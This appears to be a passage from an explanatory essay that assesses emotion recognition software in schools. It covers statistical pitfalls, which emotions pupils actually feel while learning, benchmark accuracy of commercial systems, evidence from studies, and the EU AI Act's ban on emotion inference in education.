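The average surprise score is about 0.06 in silent reading, where pupils talk 2% of the time, and about 0.19 in a discussion, where they talk 30% of the time. The school would conclude that pupils are three times as surprised in discussions, and recording more lessons would make it more confident in this mistake. The error would largely cancel if the school compared two lessons with the same amount of talking, but when pupils feel differently in two lessons, they often talk different amounts too.

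### Why 2,400 frames are not 2,400 observations

The figure of 0.006 assumed that the random errors were independent, but consecutive frames of one child are nearly the same picture. If a shadow makes a girl look sad at 10:15:00, it will probably still do so a second later. When the correlation between the errors in neighbouring frames is $r$ and fades steadily with time, the equivalent number of independent frames is roughly

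$$n_{\text{effective}} \approx n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

If the correlation between consecutive frames is 0.95, the 2,400 frames give about as much information as 62 independent frames. The random error in the average is then about 0.04, instead of the 0.006 it would be if all the frames were independent. Recording 30 frames per second would produce 72,000 rows of data but hardly any more information.

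Pupils also differ from one another in lasting ways, such as how sad their faces look at rest. Suppose a school films 25 pupils for 2,400 frames each, and such differences account for 20% of the variation in the scores. Even if the frames are otherwise independent, the 60,000 frames are worth only

$$\frac{60{,}000}{1 + 2{,}399 \times 0.2} \approx 125$$

independent frames for estimating the average of pupils in general. Longer recordings can't raise this above 125, whereas filming more pupils can.

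A statistical test that doesn't account for this will show differences that don't exist. Wang simulated a related mistake using data with no real effect. A test that treated repeated splits of the same people as independent gave false positives in 25% of the datasets, instead of the intended 5%. A test that used one average per person gave false positives in 3%.

Researchers comparing groups of pupils should therefore average each pupil's scores first and use the number of pupils, not frames, as the sample size. For a single child, the number of lessons matters more than the number of frames. A school that wants to know whether one boy looks sadder in maths than in art needs recordings of many lessons in each subject, because 2,400 frames from one maths lesson show only how he looked in that lesson.

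## Whether the categories and the uses fit a classroom

Recording more lessons helps only if pupils feel the emotions on the list during lessons. Ekman's basic emotions are reactions to urgent events, but pupils spend most of a lesson reading, listening and trying to solve problems.

Researchers who study learning use a different list, called learning-centred emotions, which includes boredom, confusion, frustration and interest. Many researchers add engaged concentration, which means being absorbed in a task. Psychologists disagree about whether confusion is an emotion, but a teacher would want to know when a child is confused.

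### What pupils feel while they learn

Baker, D'Mello and colleagues (2011), in *Better to Be Frustrated than Bored*, measured how often these states occur in people using three learning programs. Users of the first, a conversational tutor, judged their own states, while trained observers judged users of the other two, a puzzle game and an algebra program. The algebra group was the largest, with 140 pupils aged 12 to 15 in the Philippines.

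For *Automatic Detection of Learning-Centered Affective States in the Wild*, Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues later had observers watch 137 American eighth and ninth graders play a physics game in their school's computer lab.

| State | Average over three programs | Physics game |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged concentration | 60% | 77.6% |
| Confusion | 13% | 2.3% |
| Frustration | 4–6% | 13.5% |
| Boredom | 4–6% | 4.3% |
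| Delight | 4–6% | 2.3% |
| Neutral | 4–6% | not an option |
| Surprise | 1% | not an option |

Neither team's observers could choose sadness, fear or anger, so these figures can't show that those emotions are rare. *A Selective Meta-Analysis on the Relative Incidence of Discrete Affective States* (D'Mello, 2013) provides better evidence. It pooled 24 studies that together tracked 14 states in 1,740 learners, from middle school pupils to adults. Engagement was consistently frequent, and contempt, anger, disgust, sadness, fear and surprise were consistently infrequent. The only other emotions on Microsoft's old list are neutral and happiness, and the frequency of happiness varied a good deal from study to study.

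All 24 studies involved learning with technology. An ordinary lesson may contain more anger, because pupils interact more with one another. *Tracing the learning experience in a digital learning environment* (Bryce, Spear and colleagues, 2026) cites an observational study which found that most emotionally challenging situations in primary classrooms involved another child.

The psychologist Reinhard Pekrun sorts the emotions of learning by what they are about. D'Mello and Jensen, in *Emotional Learning Analytics*, describe his four groups:

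- achievement emotions, about a task or its result, such as anxiety before a test
- topic emotions, about the material, such as sympathy for a character in a novel
- social emotions, about other people, such as shame or jealousy
- epistemic emotions, about knowing and understanding, such as confusion

In Pekrun's control-value theory, achievement emotions depend on how much control pupils think they have over a task and how much the task matters to them. A pupil who cares about a test but doubts that she can pass it will probably be anxious, while one who sees no point in it will probably be bored. A teacher who knows the pupil and the test has some idea of how much control she thinks she has and how much the test matters to her, but a cropped photograph doesn't contain this information.

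The differences between these states matter because they call for different responses. Confusion sounds bad, but research by Arthur Graesser and others links it to better learning, presumably because pupils who work their way out of it have understood something new. Boredom is linked to worse learning, and it tends to last. Baker and colleagues measured how well a state predicts itself at the next observation:

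$$L = \frac{P(\text{bored next}\mid\text{bored now}) - P(\text{bored})}{1 - P(\text{bored})}$$

A value of 0 means that being bored now makes no difference to the chance of being bored three minutes later. For boredom in the algebra program, $L$ averaged 0.21. At that value, a pupil who is bored 5% of the time overall would, once bored, still be bored three minutes later in about 25% of cases. Bored pupils were also more likely than chance to start "gaming the system", for example by guessing until the program accepted an answer. None of the 39 pupils who were ever frustrated started gaming the system straight after being frustrated, and none of the 121 who were ever confused did so straight after being confused.

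### Why renaming the scores doesn't help

A school might try to make the software's categories more useful by reading "neutral" as boredom, "happy" as engagement and "angry" as frustration.

A neutral face is a poor sign of boredom because many pupils who aren't bored have one too. Suppose pupils are bored 5% of the time and always look neutral when they are, and that they are concentrating 60% of the time and look neutral for half of it. Only one in seven of the neutral faces from these two states would belong to a bored pupil. Bored pupils don't always look neutral to software, either. *Identifying and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Student Emotional Analysis* (Ashwin and Biswas, 2024) reports that commercial software labelled some of them as disgusted or sad.

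Smiling is no better as a sign of engagement. In Parsonage, Horton and Read's *The Peer Data Labelling System (PDLS)*, pupils at an English secondary school took turns doing a computer task while a classmate recorded whether they were engaged. The researchers drew ten clips at random from the 44 marked as disengaged, and the pupil was smiling or laughing in six of them. A pupil may smile because they are chatting with a friend instead of working.

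People also smile when they are frustrated. Bosch and colleagues describe an experiment by Ehsan Hoque and others in which people smiled in 90% of cases of natural frustration, but in only 10% of cases when they acted frustrated. Software trained on acted frustration would miss nearly all of the people who smiled, and a school that treated smiles as a sign of engagement would count frustrated pupils who smile as engaged.

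Emotion recognition software can mistake concentration for a negative emotion. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), software labelled people's facial expressions while they talked to an AI system. People reported feeling attentive eight times, and the software labelled five of those cases as disgust. Eight cases are very few, and the participants were not pupils in a lesson, but this kind of error would matter in a classroom because most teachers hope to see serious, attentive faces.

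Renaming the old categories would work only if each contained a single new state. In these examples, bored pupils are spread over several categories and each category contains several states, so new names cannot separate pupils whom the software has already grouped together.

Observers often use signs outside the face. The guide that Baker's observers followed lists slouching and resting the chin on a palm for boredom, scratching the head and looking at a neighbour's work for confusion, and banging on the keyboard for frustration. It also lists remarks such as "This is boring!" An emotion service crops out nearly all of this before it analyses the face.

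### Commercial software in lessons

Ashwin and Biswas's study is one of the few to use a current commercial product with children as they learn. They ran iMotions, with its Affectiva engine, on videos of 41 pupils aged 10 to 12 learning science on laptops, and of a group of 12 acting out processes such as photosynthesis while moving around the room. They compared its labels with those of HSEmotion, a free program they had retrained to recognise confusion.

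The two programs agreed on 83% of about 9.2 million labels. Their agreement doesn't show that either was right, because both were trained on some of the same collections of faces and nobody asked the pupils what they felt.

Across both groups, 31% of the labels were sadness, anger, disgust or fear. D'Mello's meta-analysis found that all four are infrequent during learning. The active lesson may have produced more of them than usual, and Ashwin and Biswas think it contained many basic emotions. But they report that the software sometimes labelled frustration as anger and made more mistakes on pupils with darker skin. It seems unlikely that the children felt these four emotions for nearly a third of their science lessons.

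Bosch and colleagues took only facial movements and head positions from the commercial software FACET, and trained their own programs to predict what the observers in the room had recorded. They tested these programs on pupils whose data they had not used for training. The AUC was 0.61 for boredom, 0.63 for frustration, 0.65 for confusion, 0.68 for engagement and 0.87 for delight, where guessing gives 0.5.

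The paper concludes that detection in a real classroom is possible, which is true in that every result beat chance. But delight was so rare that even the delight detector, by far the best of the five, would be wrong about eight or nine times for every correct report.

Hong Kong's 4 Little Trees, from the company Find Solution AI, is built on basic emotions. It analyses pupils' faces through the webcam while they do exercises. CNN reported in 2021 that it identified emotions including happiness, sadness, anger, surprise and fear, and that 83 schools in Hong Kong used it. According to the company, pupils who learned with it did 10% better in exams. But the program also records how long pupils take to answer and adapts the exercises to each child. Adapted exercises could raise marks even if the emotion scores were random. The company could test whether the emotion scores help by giving half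 the pupils the same program with the camera off.

### Checking against what pupils say

Observers' judgements of pupils can differ from what the pupils feel. In *Says Who?*, Zambrano, Nasiar and colleagues collected self-reports and observers' codes for 124 middle school pupils playing a science game. They used records of the play to build one set of detectors that predicted the self-reports and another that predicted the codes. The self-report detectors relied on features of the play that had more to do with pupils' underlying motivation, and the others on features that had more to do with what was happening at that moment. A boy who finds microbiology dull but wants to finish the game may look absorbed to an observer and report that he is bored, and both the observer's judgement and his report could be accurate. Bosch's results therefore apply to how pupils seemed to trained adults.

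The most favourable comparison of a commercial product with self-reports was done with university students. In *A Multi-Componential Analysis of Emotions during Complex Learning*, 67 undergraduates reported their emotions five times while learning about a science topic, and FaceReader analysed their faces. The self-reports and FaceReader's results agreed in 75.6% of cases after the researchers grouped similar emotions.

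Grouping makes agreement easier. Suppose, for illustration, that there were only two groups, and that 70% of the reports and 70% of the software's labels fell into the larger one. Unrelated answers would then agree in $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of cases, and the agreement beyond chance would be

$$\kappa = \frac{0.756 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.42$$

That would still be respectable, but much less impressive than 75.6% sounds. FaceReader has also done worse elsewhere. Its averaged scores were unrelated to the interest or boredom students reported after reading a text.

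In an early study in schools, which Bosch and colleagues review, Ivon Arroyo and others combined facial features with posture, skin conductance and mouse movements to predict how high school and college students said they felt. The models explained 46% of the variation in reported frustration and 29% in reported interest. However, each model used just 20 to 36 cases, and the researchers did not test them on new students.

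Bryce and colleagues filmed German third and fourth graders doing maths on tablets, in two classroom studies with more than 580 children. People rated the faces, because the researchers thought automatic systems had not been validated enough on children. The children's expressions were more positive after they learned that an answer was right than after an error, and more positive when they reported feeling better. In an earlier study they cite, by Horvers and others, the negative emotions that observers saw in 10- to 12-year-olds correlated only weakly with the children's own reports, and the positive emotions did not correlate with them.

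So children's faces carry some information about how a task is going, at least on average and right after feedback. But both studies used human raters and distinguished only between feeling good and feeling bad. It is much harder for software to pick one of seven emotions at a random moment.

Knowing a child may help in judging the child's emotions more than better software would. In *Children's expressed emotions during playful learning games* (2024), three early-years teachers all said that someone who knows a child can best judge the child's emotions. Two of them still found confusion and frustration hard to judge.

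### What the camera sees

A laboratory photograph shows one well-lit face looking straight at the camera. A camera at the front of a classroom has to cover everyone. Suppose its picture is 1,920 pixels wide and takes in 1.4 metres of the room for every metre of distance. A child's face about 14 cm wide, at a distance of $d$ metres, then covers

$$\frac{1920 \times 0.14}{1.4\,d} = \frac{192}{d}\ \text{pixels}$$

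A child's face that spans 96 pixels at two metres from the camera spans 24 at eight. Enlarging the smaller image to the network's input size does not restore the tightened eyelid that distinguishes fear from surprise.

In *Benchmarking Commercial Emotion-Detection Systems using Realistic Distortions of Facial Image Datasets*, Yang, Wang and colleagues altered 838 posed photographs and sent them to five commercial systems. The table shows the share of all pictures that each system labelled correctly.

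| Picture | Amazon | Baidu | Face++ | Microsoft | Affectiva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87% | 96% | 82% | 85% | 67% |
| Tilted 45° clockwise | 87% | 93% | 81% | 4% | 0% |
| Brightness cut by 75% | 31% | 37% | 24% | 10% | 13% |
| Heavy blur | 83% | 52% | 75% | 42% | 34% |
| Upper half of the face only | 20% | 29% | 26% | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows roughly how a medical mask or a hand over the mouth would affect the results. Microsoft and Affectiva found almost no faces in these pictures, so they returned almost no results. Amazon and Face++ found a face in more than 99% of the pictures but got most of the labels wrong. A missing score is safer for a school than a wrong score, which looks the same as a correct one.

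The software also handles a tilted flat photograph more easily than a pupil who turns to talk to a neighbour, because turning hides half the face. Wrobel, in *Limitations of Emotion Recognition from Facial Expressions*, used several cameras to film people learning on computers, and the results from two of the cameras were significantly inconsistent. If the camera angle can change which emotion the software reports, then where a pupil sits can change it too.

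Bosch and colleagues had a webcam on every monitor but still had no usable face data in 34% of cases. Pupils fidgeted, covered their faces and crowded around one another's screens. They were talking about the task in 21% of observations, which could be mistaken for surprise because expression software tends to classify open mouths that way.

A system that films several pupils must also track which face belongs to which child. Ashwin and Biswas matched faces from one frame to the next by assuming that nobody moves far in a thirtieth of a second. Their method was right 91% of the time, and they corrected the rest by hand. Nobody would be there to correct a live system's errors, so some of one child's scores could end up in another child's record.

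### Thirty pupils and one teacher

The best argument for using this software is that a teacher cannot watch thirty faces at once. Observers in the physics study spent up to 20 seconds on each pupil, so checking a class of thirty could take ten minutes, and the teacher would have to stop teaching to do it. Quiet pupils are the most affected, because they may be confused for half a lesson without asking for help. Developers make a similar case. *Real-Time Facial Expression Recognition Using Deep Learning* (2022) proposes that teachers could use recognised emotions to improve their lessons, and *Classroom Emotion Monitoring Based on Image Processing* (2024) presents its system as a way to give teachers information they lack while teaching.

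Some systems that respond to emotion have helped learners. D'Mello and Jensen describe an experiment in which 84 learners had two 30-minute sessions with a computer tutor. One version of the tutor reacted to boredom, confusion and frustration, and the other did not. The version that reacted helped learners who knew little about the subject, but only in the second session. It was less effective for learners who knew a lot, and for everyone in the first session. In another project, a dashboard told teachers which pupils seemed bored, satisfied or confused. Boredom increased less over the semester, and teachers could spend their time on pupils' understanding instead of discipline.

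These results support the idea of responding to pupils' emotions, but they are weak evidence that happiness and anger scores from a commercial service would help a teacher. The tutor combined facial features with body movements and the learner's actions in the program, and both systems were designed to detect learning-centred emotions.

A school may not need a camera. D'Mello and Jensen also review detectors that use only what pupils do in a learning program, such as asking for hints or pausing a video. For one maths program, these scored between 0.63 and 0.68 on a measure similar to AUC, close to Bosch's results for every state except delight. The comparison is loose because the pupils and programs differed. In the physics game, detectors based on pupils' actions were less accurate than those based on faces, but they worked in almost every case, compared with 65% for the face detectors.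 Action-based detectors can't be used when pupils are working on paper.

The harm a wrong label does depends on how the school uses it. Bosch and colleagues recommend responses that do little damage if the detector is wrong, such as offering an easier problem after apparent frustration. A pupil who wasn't frustrated loses a minute or two. A report to a parent or a mark for engagement based on a wrong label is much harder to undo.

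Scoring pupils on engagement would also give them a reason to act engaged. In 2026 Nanjing University reportedly installed cameras and an AI system in 113 classrooms. A leaked screenshot described in China Digital Times's *Translations* (2026) showed a "heads-up rate" of 92.63% for one class. The blogger Ye Kefei objected that a student with her head down may be reading the textbook while one looking up may be daydreaming, and predicted that students would start to pose for the algorithm.

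This system tracks posture in adults, and Ye's point is a prediction, not an observation. Still, schoolchildren would very likely behave the same way. They already say that they control their expressions in front of classmates, and smiling at a screen is easier than understanding the lesson. Once pupils smile for the system, its scores stop measuring even the little that they measured before. Pupils also have to think about their expressions during the lesson.

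Pupils are divided on whether they would accept monitoring. Parsonage and colleagues asked children aged 11 and 12 how accepting they would be of a system that monitored their engagement in class. The average rating was 6.5 out of 10, but eight of the 21 who answered gave it 5 or less. They were rating an imaginary system, after a session in which they had done the monitoring themselves.

### The EU ban and the rules elsewhere

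The EU's AI Act bans selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The exception covers systems intended for medical or safety reasons, such as a therapeutic tool. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission interprets it narrowly, so a school can't rely on it just by citing pupils' wellbeing. The guidelines also treat software that infers pupils' interest or attention from their faces as prohibited, so changing the software's label from "happy" to "engaged" doesn't avoid the ban.

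The Act's preamble gives scientific reasons for the ban. It says that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person does not always express an emotion in the same way. It also criticises these systems for limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues used the same three criteria in their 2019 review of the evidence. Better software would not remove the preamble's other reason, the imbalance of power between a school and its pupils, who can't easily move to another classroom if they dislike the camera.

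The ban covers accurate and inaccurate systems alike, so a European school could not use tutoring software that infers boredom from students' faces, even if a good trial showed that it helped. Researchers can still run such a trial because the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The Commission interprets the ban as applying to inferences from biometric data, which include facial images, so detectors that use only quiz answers and requests for hints probably fall outside it.

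Other places have no comparable rule, or have rules about facial recognition instead. Privacy International's *Mapping Facial Recognition in Schools*, published in November 2026, describes a planned attendance system in the Indian state of Karnataka that would cover more than 52,000 schools, and cites reports of facial recognition in nearly 1,000 schools in China. Most of these systems identify pupils without scoring their emotions, although Privacy International says some schools also use the technology to gauge engagement. New York State has banned facial recognition in schools, and in November 2024 the UN's special rapporteur on the right to education recommended that other governments do the same.

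A ban on identifying pupils may not cover emotion scoring, because software can label 40% of a class as looking bored without identifying anyone. The EU's rule avoids this gap by prohibiting the emotion inference itself. In a country without such a rule, a school can still buy a service that EU schools may not use, and the head teacher who decides has probably seen little more than the provider's own accuracy figures.
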